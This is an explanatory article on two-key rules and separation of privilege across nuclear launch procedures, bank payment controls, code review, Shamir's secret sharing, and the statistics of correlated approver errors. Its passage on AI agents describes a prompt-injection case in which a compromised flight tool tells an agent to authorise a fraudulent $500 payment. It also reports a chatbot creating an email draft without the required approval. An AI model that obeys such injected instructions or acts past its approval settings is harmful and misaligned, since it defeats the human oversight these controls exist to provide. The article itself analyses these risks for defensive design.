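# Separation of privilege and two-person rules in high-stakes AI decisions

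## What a two-key rule is and how it differs from similar controls

Separation of privilege is a principle of computer security under which a protected action needs two or more keys, each held by a different party. A key can be a piece of metal, a password, a signature or a click on an "approve" button. A bank's safe-deposit box opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's, and a nuclear weapon fires only if two people give the correct command. Companies apply the same idea to large payments. The principle is now also used in artificial intelligence, to decide who must agree before an AI system acts and who may handle the files that make up the system.

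A second key helps only if its holder would refuse in cases where the first holder wrongly agreed. Two approvers who had the same training, read the same document or answer to the same boss may well make the same mistake. The hard question about every two-key rule is how much the second approval adds when the approvers have such things in common.

### The principle of 1975

Computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included separation of privilege among eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that, where feasible, a mechanism that requires two keys is "more robust and flexible" than one that opens to anybody with a single key, and they credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this observation is relevant to computers. They reasoned that once the mechanism is locked, its owner can physically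 separate the keys and give each to a different program, organisation or person. After that, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" can expose the information.

The word "single" limits the argument, which doesn't cover two failures at once or a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards together. The argument also depends on the owner actually separating the keys, because two keys kept on one ring are in practice one key.

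Saltzer and Schroeder worded the principle broadly enough to cover any case where access must meet two or more conditions. A cash machine that asks one customer for a card and a PIN would qualify. This stops a thief who has only the card, but it doesn't restrain the customer, who has both. The stricter sense of the principle, in which different parties hold the keys, is the one that matters for high-stakes decisions.

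Writers disagree about how the principle has fared since then. Richard Smith, in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), listed it among the five of the eight principles that still thrive, sometimes under the name "segregation of duties". Adam Shostack, in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005) on the Shostack + Friends Blog, nominated it as the most ignored of the eight because every major operating system still had an all-powerful administrator account. Both can be right, since Smith looked mainly at textbooks and standards and Shostack at how operating systems work. An organisation can write a two-key rule into its procedures and then run it on a machine where one administrator can override it.

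### Four controls in one payment office

Suppose a clerk at a company enters suppliers' invoices, a manager approves them, and payment software instructs the bank to pay them.

Least privilege means that each person or program holds only the permissions its task needs. A clerk's account can enter invoices but cannot open the salary files, and a payment system can draw on only one bank account. Saltzer and Schroeder put this principle on the same list as separation of privilege, and the two are easy to confuse because their names are similar. Least privilege limits the damage one party can do without involving a second party.

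Separation of duties divides the steps of one process among different people so that no one can complete it alone. For example, the entry *SoD* in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. A company can enforce the division statically, by creating "clerk" and "manager" roles that nobody may hold together. Or it can enforce the division dynamically, at the moment of use, by letting a person do either job but never both on the same invoice. The dynamic form lets a manager fill in for a sick clerk, provided somebody else approves what the manager entered.

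Dual control requires two authorised parties to take part in the same action. In the payment office, money leaves only when the clerk and the manager have both confirmed the same payment. In the *Banking and Bookkeeping* chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), Ross Anderson contrasts dual control with what he calls functional separation, where staff act on a transaction in complementary ways. His example is corporate purchasing. A line manager decides to buy, a purchasing clerk raises the order, a store clerk records the delivery, an accounts clerk matches the invoice against both records and raises a cheque, and the accounts manager signs it.

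Functional separation and dual control often work at different times. Functional separation may let a wrong act through and expose it afterwards. For example, a bank cashier can easily take cash, so the bank counts the cash every day before the cashiers go home. Dual control is meant to stop the act beforehand. Anderson recommends extra effort on prevention, perhaps through dual control, where a wrong act would be discovered late and be difficult to recover from. Yet he considers functional separation often the more important of the two, because it separates know-how as well as access. This is a serious argument against relying on a second approval alone, though Anderson concedes that some people, such as the chief auditor, have to understand the whole process.

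The two-person rule is dual control in which both parties are people and each can detect a wrong act by the other. NIST's glossary contains a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, under *separation of duties*, the second person can be any authorised user other than the first. In the strong version, under *two-person control*, two authorised people continuously watch the material, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or forbidden step in the task. The entry on *dual authorization* also requires this ability. Software can enforce the weak version by comparing two user names, but a manager who approves invoices without reading them still satisfies it. Software cannot easily enforce the strong version, because it depends on whether the manager reads the invoice and what the manager knows about it.

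A company can satisfy any one of these controls and still break another:

| Arrangement in the payment office | Control it satisfies | Control it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's account can send supplier payments without approval, and can do nothing else | Least privilege | Separation of duties; dual control |
| The clerk enters and the manager approves, but both accounts can also open the salary files | Separation of duties | Least privilege |
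| The clerk and an automatic fraud filter must both accept each payment | Dual control | Two-person rule |
| Clerk and manager both examine and confirm each payment, but the clerk alone keeps the books and checks them against the bank statements | Two-person rule | Separation of duties between keeping the record and checking it |

Under the last arrangement, if a bad payment gets past the manager, only the clerk is in a position to find it, and a dishonest clerk can keep it hidden.

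Official usage is looser than these definitions. NIST's catalogue of security controls treats "dual authorisation" and "two-person control" as synonyms (*AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, in the copy at myctrl.tools), so "two-person control" in a policy document may mean only that two logins are required.

### Error, deception and betrayal

Accidents, deception and breaches of trust are different dangers, so a second key that works well against one may do little against another.

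A clerk might make an honest error, such as typing 10,000 where the invoice reads 1,000. A useful second person for catching it is one who knows roughly what the supplier charges and compares the entry with the invoice. It hardly matters if the two are friends or if the clerk knows the manager's password, because an honest clerk will not exploit either fact. A dishonest clerk could use either one to defeat the check. Saltzer and Schroeder made this distinction in a footnote, noting that a device for preventing mistakes is of little value as protection if the user can bypass it on purpose.

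Deception can defeat a two-key rule even when both key holders are honest. A fraudster sends a convincing copy of a supplier's invoice with a new bank account number, and the clerk enters the number correctly. If the manager compares the entry with the same forged invoice, everything matches and the manager approves. Checking carefully for typing errors doesn't help, because there are none. It would help to check the account number against an independent source, such as by calling the supplier at the phone number the company already had on file.

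In a case of betrayal, the clerk is the forger, so it matters who chooses the approver, whether the clerk can log in as the manager, and whether the manager would share the proceeds. NIST's catalogue presents dual authorisation mainly as a defence against insiders, people who misuse legitimate access, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Its companion rule on separation of duties, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, aims to reduce malicious activity "without collusion". Neither control fully protects against two people who have agreed to steal.

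These aims can conflict. If the company brings in a different manager every week, a corrupt partnership has less time to form, but each manager also knows less about what suppliers normally charge, so mistakes probably pass more easily. If two strangers sat in separate locked rooms, each with a security token but no copy of the invoice, an outsider would find it hard to impersonate both, but they would catch no errors. A second key also delays or blocks some actions that should go ahead, which is why NIST, in its catalogue, tells organisations to weigh that risk where safety needs an immediate response.

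### AI agents and model weights

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote out. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, produce text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine such a model with other components so that it can call and run external tools. A tool call is a structured request from the model, for example to delete a file or pay an invoice, which ordinary software then carries out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes this ability to act as the important difference from earlier generative AI.

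Before some tool calls, the software pauses and shows the user an approval prompt, a message with a choice to allow or refuse. The agent is then in the clerk's position and the user in the manager's. By the definitions above, this is dual control but cannot be a two-person rule, because only one party is a person. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and four of them used approval prompts at least some of the time. Some could also hand the decision to an "auto-reviewer", a second AI check that approves or refuses in the user's place, so that neither party is a person. The researchers also saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking them, although it was set to "Needs approval".

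AI agents can be similarly deceived through prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel agent program that queries a compromised flight-search tool. The tool's reply contains an instruction to authorise a fraudulent payment of $500. A user who sees only the program's summary of that payment is no better able to detect the fraud than the manager with the forged invoice.

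In their lists of principles, designers of agents have so far paid more attention to least privilege than to second keys. Zhang and colleagues based their design on four principles, three of them from Saltzer and Schroeder, but did not include separation of privilege. Bengio and colleagues list ten principles for managing agents, starting with least privilege and ending with human oversight, but none explicitly requires two keys. Practice lags even on least privilege. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe that an agent typically has access to every tool, whether or not its task requires it. The meaning of "separation of privilege" has also shifted. Michael and Roesner use the term for designs that assign different language models to different tasks, which is closer to separation of duties unless some action needs the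 consent of two of those models.

In the other AI setting for two-key rules, a person takes the clerk's place. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that weights capture what the model has learned, which lets other people reuse or modify it. Some staff at an AI laboratory have to work with the weights, and one of them might make a mistake, be tricked or steal a copy. The laboratory has no dependable way to recall a copied file, whereas a bank can sometimes recall a payment. Anderson's reasoning about late discovery and difficult recovery makes weights a strong candidate for dual control.

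### What independence would have to mean

Whether the two keys fail separately depends on what their holders have in common. Software engineers have long faced this question, because companies hire outside teams to check critical programs. A 1993 report from the National Academies Press described independence as the most misunderstood feature of such checking and assessed it along three dimensions, including the technical and the managerial. For two-key rules, four dimensions are more useful: information, judgement, incentives and credentials.

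Separate information means that the second approver can check the facts without relying on the first. For example, the manager telephones the supplier, or the user opens the payment order instead of relying on the agent's description of it. This is the main defence against deception, and it also helps guard against error.

Two people can have separate sources and still reason alike. Separate judgement means that the second approver reasons their own way to a conclusion, without starting from the first party's answer, and has enough skill to reach a sound one. A check is independent if the approver makes it before seeing that answer, and primed if they make it afterwards. Shared training threatens this independence even if neither person has seen the other's answer, because people who were taught the same things may have the same blind spots. This can lead to correlated error, a tendency to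 be wrong on the same cases. The same concern applies to two copies of one AI model.

An approver may also see that a payment is wrong and sign anyway. The second approver has separate incentives if they neither gain from the action nor suffer for refusing it. A manager whose bonus depends on prompt payment lacks this independence, and so does a junior engineer whose supervisor is requesting access to the weights.

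Separate credentials mean that no one person or program can use both keys. Different passwords alone don't ensure this. Anderson points out that a system administrator might create two fictitious users who together authorise a large payment, and that malicious software might take over both managers' accounts. He adds that taking over two clerks' computers is simpler than corrupting two clerks, particularly if all the firm's machines have the same configuration. In such cases the payment system records two approvals although the second person never saw the payment, so that person's information, judgement and honesty provide no protection.

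## How two-person control is written into nuclear, banking and software rules

American nuclear rules specify what a second person must know and be able to do. Rules for payments and software more often require only that a second person approve, and let whoever applies them decide what that person must know and be able to do.

### Two people at a nuclear weapon

The US Department of Defense, in *Nuclear Surety*, calls the two-person rule the most important aspect of procedural security for nuclear weapons. During any authorised access to a weapon, at least two people must be present who hold clearances, have passed a reliability programme and know the task. Each must be able to detect a wrong or forbidden step.

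The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020) sets rules for "no-lone zones" on its bases, areas where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical component. A violation occurs once a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if they touched nothing. Being out of sight is not in itself a violation. When three or more people are present, for example, one may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon. Anyone who notices a wrong step must act at once to stop it and then report it.

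The rules limit who can form a pair. Two people who both have only interim certification cannot, and a guard at the entrance cannot be the partner of a technician inside. An unqualified visitor with a job to do needs two qualified escorts who would recognise a mistake in that job. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from any two-person team that could reach a weapon. These people have seen sensitive information about how someone might bypass a weapon's safeguards and set it off. They would probably be good at both spotting and hiding sabotage, and the ban suggests that the Department worries more about the hiding.

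Every candidate for this work is first screened for reliability. Investigators check the candidate's background, medical staff assess their fitness, and officials review the personnel file and verify professional qualifications. In an interview, the candidate can disclose anything that might affect the decision. A certifying official then judges the candidate's reliability, which is re-evaluated periodically for as long as they do the job.

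Screening makes betrayal less likely, but it does little to ensure that two people judge independently. The U.S. Air Force sets requirements for each team member individually, but they don't require the two to come from different units or answer to different commanders. Its *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) does require some separation in one case. Before a simulated launch, a two-person team must inspect the launch site, and neither member may have been on the maintenance team that prepared it.

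The U.S. Air Force has become more modest about what two-person control can achieve. *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) aimed to "make sure" that a lone individual could not perform an incorrect act. By 2020 the aim was to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The Department's 2024 definition of "prevent" also excludes absolute assurance, and the recorded lapses in nuclear units justify that caution.

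### From the order to the launch

Two-person control doesn't protect against two people who conspire, so nuclear forces also require codes that neither of them holds. A permissive action link is a device in or attached to a weapon system that blocks arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. Crews of land-based missiles also need a launch code from outside, which they receive only after the president has authorised its use. The Air Force's missile rules bar any individual, courier team or installation team from having a combination of codes that reveals what is needed to enable or launch a weapon.

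Two certified officers are on duty in each launch control centre for the Air Force's Minuteman III missiles. One may sleep at quiet times, but both must be awake at certain times, such as when the container holding the authentication materials is unlocked. Both must confirm that an order is genuine before they send any command.

They then enable the missile. In F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, senior code controller Christopher Picinni compares this step to cocking a pistol. To fire, the crew must turn a key and three "cooperative launch switches" at the same time. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, the two keys in an older Minuteman II capsule were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

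All of this produces one launch vote. A launch takes votes from two separate crews, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force. The National Park Service describes the procedure at Delta One, a Minuteman capsule, where the other vote could come from another capsule or from an airborne command centre.

The missile rules complicate this account because a single launch vote apparently takes effect if no other capsule cancels it in time. A "one-vote timer" of at least 30 minutes gives crews in other capsules time to notice the command and cancel it. The rule presumably exists so that one surviving crew could still launch after an attack. The timer protects against a lone launch only if someone in another capsule is awake and still connected to the silo.

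That is why at least two capsules must normally be able to monitor each silo and cancel a launch there. If only one can, either maintenance staff lock the missile in a safe position or the capsule switches to a special mode. In this mode, its installed control panel normally holds only the cancellation code, so the crew can stop a launch but not start one. At high readiness, the Air Force may instead put two full two-officer crews in the same capsule. Both crews must authenticate the order, but they are less separate than crews in different places.

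### The president needs no second consent

These controls apply only after someone has decided to launch. Under the Department's 2024 policy, only the president can authorize the use of American nuclear weapons. The president can ask military advisers for their views, but they must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The *Defense Primer* (2020) states that the president does not need the agreement of the advisers or Congress.

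Two-person control therefore covers the execution of a launch and not the decision. Missile officers check that an order is genuine, but this check does not show whether the order is wise or rests on a false warning. If a president acted on a false alarm, every later key holder could do their job perfectly and the missiles would still launch. A third crew would not help, because it would rely on the same order. The Department's definition of "deliberate unauthorized use" has the same limit, since it excludes any detonation that the president authorised, however bad the reasons.

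If a second person had to consent at the top, that person could delay or block a response during an attack. But without that requirement, one can't judge from the number of keys further down how well the system guards against a bad decision.

### Releasing a payment

Banks call their usual form of dual control "maker-checker". One employee, the maker, enters a payment with the recipient's name, account number and amount. The payment software holds it until another employee, the checker, releases it or sends it back. The software compares user names and blocks makers from releasing their own payments. A well-designed system also cancels the approval if anyone edits the payment afterward, because otherwise a maker could get a harmless payment approved and then change the account number.

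The check's independence depends on what the checker sees. Someone who looks at the completed entry and clicks "release" is primed by the amount already entered. Some systems instead hide the amount, require the checker to retype it from the invoice, and hold the payment if the two entries differ. Retyping should catch more typing errors, but it doesn't detect a forged invoice.

Companies usually guard against forgery with a call-back, in which an employee phones the number already on file before the company pays into a new or changed account. The check fails if the employee dials the number printed on the forged invoice instead.

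Double-checking everything takes a lot of staff time, so organisations set thresholds. A company might let one checker release payments of up to $10,000, require two checkers up to $250,000, and add a call-back above that. A dishonest maker could then enter a $45,000 payment as five payments of $9,000, each of which needs only one checker. A limit on the daily total to any one recipient can stop this if the payments are made on the same day, but not if the maker spreads them over a week.

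Sensible thresholds depend on what the company normally pays. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on bank transfers, includes call-backs among the "security procedures" that a bank and its customer can agree on. A court deciding whether a procedure was commercially reasonable likewise considers the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments, among other factors.

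Banks use dual custody for cash and valuables. Each of two employees knows half of the vault's combination, or one knows the combination and the other carries a key, and both count what goes in and out. The lock can require two people to open the vault, but it can't enforce the counting.

### Clark and Wilson's model

In 1987, David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this kind of office practice into a security policy for computers. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier work on data security had served the defence establishment's need for confidentiality at the expense of integrity. A bank wants to keep balances secret, but preventing improper changes to them is at least as important.

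The model starts from the well-formed transaction. Employees cannot edit the ledger directly and can only run approved programs, such as one that records an invoice and adjusts all affected accounts together. The computer keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. It also records every transaction in a log that programs can add to but not erase.

Someone has to certify that this list lets no single user carry out every step of a payment. The person who certifies a program may not also run it on the live accounts, because they might approve a program that pays them and then run it.

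Clark and Wilson divided their nine rules into four that a computer enforces and five that people have to certify. A computer can turn away a user who is not on the list, but it cannot check whether the list is sensible or whether the goods on an invoice arrived. To check that the goods arrived, Clark and Wilson relied on having different people order, receive and pay for them.

Their paper drew enough interest that an invitational workshop took up the subject that October. But Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, found that a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions failed to meet Clark and Wilson's rules, even though it followed a well-defined and sensible policy that included separation of duties. They also described a real commercial case of dynamic separation of duties, which a fixed list of users and programs cannot express because the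 computer has to keep a record of who handled each transaction.

### Dual authorisation and code review

Many organisations now take their wording from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Its control on dual authorisation, AC-3(2), is a single sentence with a blank for the commands or actions that need two approvals. Each organisation fills in the blank itself, so it can comply even if it leaves out its most dangerous command. Under AC-5, the control on separation of duties, each organisation also identifies which duties need separating and sets access permissions to match. NIST's one firm example is that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions. NIST also advises organisations to look across all their systems, since someone may be able to complete a whole process by combining permissions from two systems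 that are harmless separately.

AC-3(2) requires two authorised individuals to approve an action, but does not require either of them to understand it. NIST is more demanding about software. Where two filters inspect files passing between security domains, NIST defines independence as having different code bases and supporting libraries, and gives the example of two image filters built on different vendors' libraries. AC-3(2) has no equivalent for people, such as different training or a different manager, which is strange because people can share blind spots just as filters can.

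Software companies also apply dual control to changes in their own programs by requiring code review. A colleague reviews each proposed change, which cannot enter the shared repository until they approve it. On GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, authors cannot approve their own proposals. A project can also set GitHub to discard an approval if the author adds more code afterwards, the same safeguard that payment systems need against late edits. But by default, administrators can bypass these rules.

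A code reviewer can see the whole change, whereas a bank checker may see only a summary of a payment. However, the repository does not show whether the reviewer read the change.

### Shamir's threshold scheme

Whoever runs a computer can usually override a rule that compares user names. Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee, because it can ensure that nobody holds a complete key until enough people cooperate. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret, such as a decryption key, into n pieces so that any k of them recover it but k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

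With a quorum of two, the scheme hides the secret in a straight line. Suppose the secret is 4. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

q(x) = 4 + 3x

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Alice receives the height at x = 1, which is 7. Bob receives the height at x = 2, which is 10, and Carol the height at x = 3, which is 13. Alice and Bob can combine their points to find the secret. The line rises by 3 from Alice's point to Bob's, so its height at x = 0 must be 7 − 3 = 4. Any other pair can do the same. Alice alone cannot find the secret, because a line through her one point could have any height at x = 0.

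With ordinary numbers, Alice might still be able to rule out some secrets. If she knew that the slope was a positive whole number, for instance, she could rule out every secret above 6. Shamir therefore used remainders after division by a prime number. With the prime 11, Carol's 13 becomes 2, while 7 and 10 stay the same. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope from 0 to 10 now fits Alice's point. A secret of 4 goes with a slope of 3, and a secret of 9 goes with a slope of 9, because 9 + 9 = 18, which leaves 7 after division by 11. Since all eleven slopes were equally likely at the start, Alice's piece gives her no reason to prefer one secret to another.

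A quorum of three uses a parabola instead of a line, because three points are needed to determine a parabola, and a quorum of k uses a curve of degree k − 1. Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1 pieces as a good balance between protecting against loss and protecting against theft. With five pieces and a quorum of three, the owner can lose two pieces and still recover the secret, while a thief who has two learns nothing. Physical locks are much less practical, as in a textbook puzzle Shamir cited, where letting any six of eleven scientists open a cabinet would take 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

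His business example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one piece, and a signing machine accepts any three cards, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. The company can also give senior people more pieces. If the president's card holds three, the president can sign alone. The scheme therefore guarantees a second person's consent only if the company gives no one three or more pieces.

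The scheme still requires some trust. The machine has to assemble the complete key briefly before destroying it, so someone who tampered with the machine could keep a copy. Whoever made the pieces also knew the key. And three executives can meet the quorum by inserting their cards without reading the cheque.

### Procedure and mechanism

In its doctrine on nuclear operations, the U.S. Air Force relies both on mechanical systems, such as permissive action links, and on measures that people carry out, such as the two-person rule. Its storage rules don't require two people to watch a critical component if it is in a vault or storage container in a no-lone zone, behind two padlocks that no individual can open alone, with detectors that report to a staffed post elsewhere. Locks and detectors can replace the two people here because nobody should be touching the component. During a repair, somebody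 has to touch it, so the Air Force needs two people who understand the work well enough to tell a correct repair from sabotage.

Machines are good at enforcing separate credentials, and that is what most of these rules secure:

| Rule | Independence it secures | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear two-person rule | Both people see the work first-hand and can judge it | That they keep watching and report lapses, including a partner's |
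| Launch votes | Separate credentials, normally in separate places | That the order is a good one |
| Maker-checker | Separate credentials | That the checker examines the payment |
| Call-back | Separate information | That the caller uses the number on file |
| Dual authorisation under AC-3(2) | Separate credentials | That the organisation lists the right actions and picks approvers who understand them |
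| Mandatory code review | Separate credentials, and access to the whole change | That the reviewer reads it and no administrator bypasses the rule |
| Shamir's scheme | Separate credentials, with no complete key for an administrator to misuse | The maker of the pieces, the machine that joins them, and the holders' judgement |

None of the rules in the table requires the two people to have separate incentives. Nuclear screening is meant to select trustworthy people, but it doesn't remove their reasons to go along with a partner or a superior. A checker whose manager wants a payment sent today can satisfy every rule above by clicking "release".

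Procedures and mechanisms also fail in different ways. A procedure depends on people following it every time, and a tired crew can skip it without leaving a trace. A mechanism isn't affected by fatigue, but people have to trust whoever configured it, and one bad setting affects every later approval.

Both kinds of rule also need exceptions. The Air Force allows departures from the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security, but war plan exercises do not count as emergencies. NIST's catalogue includes an "audited override", which lets people in defined roles bypass access controls under defined conditions, such as a threat to life, and leaves a record for auditors. If one person can invoke such an override, that person can bypass the two-person rule alone, and auditors can only find misuse afterwards. But under the Air Force's missile rules,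 nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a valid and authenticated order, even in an emergency.

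## What probability theory says a second approval adds

Suppose two managers must both approve every supplier payment. Of the payments they ought to refuse, the first manager wrongly approves 10% and the second 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, we can multiply these rates to find that 0.5% of bad payments get past both. If the same payments tend to fool both managers, the share is larger and can be as high as 5%, ten times the first figure.

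### The chance that both approvers are wrong

The two managers wrongly accept bad payments at rates p1 and p2. For each bad payment, a manager scores 1 for accepting it and 0 for refusing it. The product of the two scores is 1 only if both managers accept, so its average over all bad payments is the rate of false agreement. That average equals p1·p2 plus the covariance of the two scores, which is positive if the managers tend to err on the same payments.

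The correlation ρ is the covariance put on a standard scale, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the managers err on exactly the same payments. To get it, statisticians divide the covariance by the standard deviation of each manager's scores, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a manager with error rate p. The rate of false agreement is therefore:

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

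*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of AI models that judge the same claims, but the derivation works for any two approvers. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the first term is 0.5%. The square roots are 0.3 and about 0.218, so a correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points, which brings the share of bad payments that both managers accept to about 2.5%.

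Even without knowing ρ, one can put limits on the answer. The pair cannot wrongly accept more than the more careful manager does alone. And if the two error rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable. These are the Fréchet limits:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ rate of false agreement ≤ min(p1, p2)

For the two managers, the limits are 0% and 5%. In the worst case, every payment that fools the second manager also fools the first. The correlation is then about 0.69 rather than 1, because the first manager is also fooled by some payments that the second catches. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore nearly halfway to the worst case.

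| Relation between the managers' errors | Bad payments that both accept, per 1,000 | Chance that the second accepts a payment the first wrongly accepted | Share of the second manager's errors that the first catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 5% | 90% |
| ρ = 0.3 | about 25 | about 25% | about 51% |
| Worst case | 50 | 50% | 0% |

Correlation between approvers' errors increases joint mistakes proportionally more when the approvers are careful. If two managers each miss 40% of bad payments, a correlation of 0.3 raises the share they both approve from 16% to 23%. If they each miss only 1%, the same correlation raises that share from 0.01% to 0.31%, roughly a thirtyfold increase. An organisation with excellent staff who think alike may therefore greatly overestimate its safety if it assumes their errors are independent.

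A second approver whose errors are independent of the first's can add more protection than a more accurate one whose errors are correlated. For example, an independent approver who missed 24% of bad payments would do slightly better alongside the first manager than the correlated one who misses 5%. But Gorbett and colleagues caution that a more diverse checker may make so many extra errors that false agreement doesn't fall.

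Two managers can make correlated errors without speaking to each other, because some bad payments are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 90% of bad payments contain typing errors, and each manager misses 5% of these. The other 10% involve forged invoices, and each manager misses 55% of those. Each manager then misses 10% of bad payments overall. If their errors were independent, 1% of bad payments would get past both. Instead, 3.25% do, nearly all of them forgeries, and the correlation between the managers' errors is 0.25. If the second manager started phoning suppliers and so missed only 5% of the forgeries, the share of bad payments that get past both would drop to 0.5%.

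### Estimates for human checkers

Few organisations know how correlated their approvers' errors are. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem when estimating how often operator mistakes would combine to cause an accident. Guttmann and Swain's 1983 *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* offered a method called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between two actions, such as an operator's step and a colleague's check of it. A formula for that level then converts the second person's basic error rate, k, into the probability that they err if the first person already has.

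A basic rate of 1% is realistic for some tasks. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, use that figure for an operator who omits a step from a long written procedure that has no boxes to tick. If both people have a 1% error rate, the formulas give:

| Level of dependence | Formula | Chance that the second errs after the first has | Chance that both err |
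|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 5.95% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 15.1% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Even low dependence makes a joint error about six times as likely as it would be if the checkers were independent. At low dependence, making the second checker ten times as careful, with a basic error rate of 0.1%, would reduce the chance that both err only from 0.060% to 0.051%, because most of the remaining risk comes from whatever the two have in common.

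The formulas are closely related to the one for false agreement. If both people have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that the second errs when the first has erred is ρ + (1 − ρ)p. Low, moderate and high dependence correspond to ρ values of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5.

These values look more precise than they are. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Choosing a level also takes judgement. Bell and Swain advise "low" for a case much closer to independence than to complete dependence, "high" for one very close to complete dependence, and "moderate" if the analyst can't place the case in either group.

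Yang and Park tried to measure dependence by having students operate a simplified nuclear simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14%. The evidence is thin because each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and the researchers had to assume a basic error rate. Every pair also had at least one joint failure, which biases the estimates upwards. The experiment measured successive mistakes by one operator, not a second person's check. The results give reason to doubt THERP's numbers, but they don't yet provide better ones for approvers.

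Newer methods put less weight on fixed percentages. In 2021, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a model in which analysts work out how the first failure changes the situation for the next action. For a payment, an analyst might note that a wrong entry by the clerk also changes what the manager sees on the screen.

### More than two approvers

If two approvers share blind spots, an organisation may be tempted to add a third or a ninth. A formula from survey statistics, named after Leslie Kish, shows how quickly the benefit runs out. Averaging n independent votes divides their random variation by n. If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, the variation shrinks less, and the group carries only as much information as this number of independent votes:

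n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, two approvers count as 1.5 independent votes, three as 1.9 and nine as 2.6. The total never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here, however many approvers are added. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine AI models and found that they provided about as much information as two independent votes.

The effective number of votes describes an average or a majority vote, and it can mislead when a rule requires everyone's consent. Two managers with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.3 count as about 1.54 votes. Raising 10% to the power of 1.54 gives an estimate that 2.9% of bad payments would get past both, but the formula for false agreement gives 3.7%. The Kish formula also assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, so it understates how much a ninth approver from outside adds to eight who were trained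 together.

### Wrongful refusals, delay and absent key holders

When either manager can block a payment, a good payment is stopped if either one wrongly refuses it. If each wrongly refuses 2% of good payments and these errors are independent, the pair refuses almost 4%. Correlation between their errors lowers that rate, to 2% if both managers wrongly refuse the same payments.

Because bad payments are usually rare, a second approval can add far more wrongful refusals than it stops bad payments. Suppose 10 payments in 10,000 are bad. The first manager alone would let one of them through on average and refuse about 200 good payments. Adding the second manager, with a 5% error rate on bad payments and a correlation of 0.3, cuts the expected number of bad payments that get through to about 0.25. If the managers' wrongful refusals are independent, the second manager also adds about 196 wrongful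 refusals, or roughly 260 for each bad payment stopped. This is worthwhile if a bad payment loses $50,000 and a phone call can sort out a wrongful refusal, but not if refusals are themselves dangerous, as when the action is an emergency shutdown.

Good actions also have to wait for both managers. If each manager answers within an hour 90% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, both do so only 81% of the time. A company can reduce the delay by appointing a third manager and accepting any two approvals. This 2-of-3 quorum is the smallest version of the ratio that Shamir recommended for splitting keys. With three such managers, at least two answer within an hour 97.2% of the time.

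Requiring approval from any two of three managers lets through more bad payments than requiring it from a fixed pair. If each manager independently accepts 5% of bad payments, a fixed pair accepts 0.25% of them. Under the 2-of-3 rule, a clerk refused by one manager can try the remaining one, so 0.725% get through, almost three times as many.

| Rule | Good payments that get enough answers within an hour | Bad payments approved if all managers are available |
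|---|---|---|
| One manager | 90% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 81% | 0.25% |
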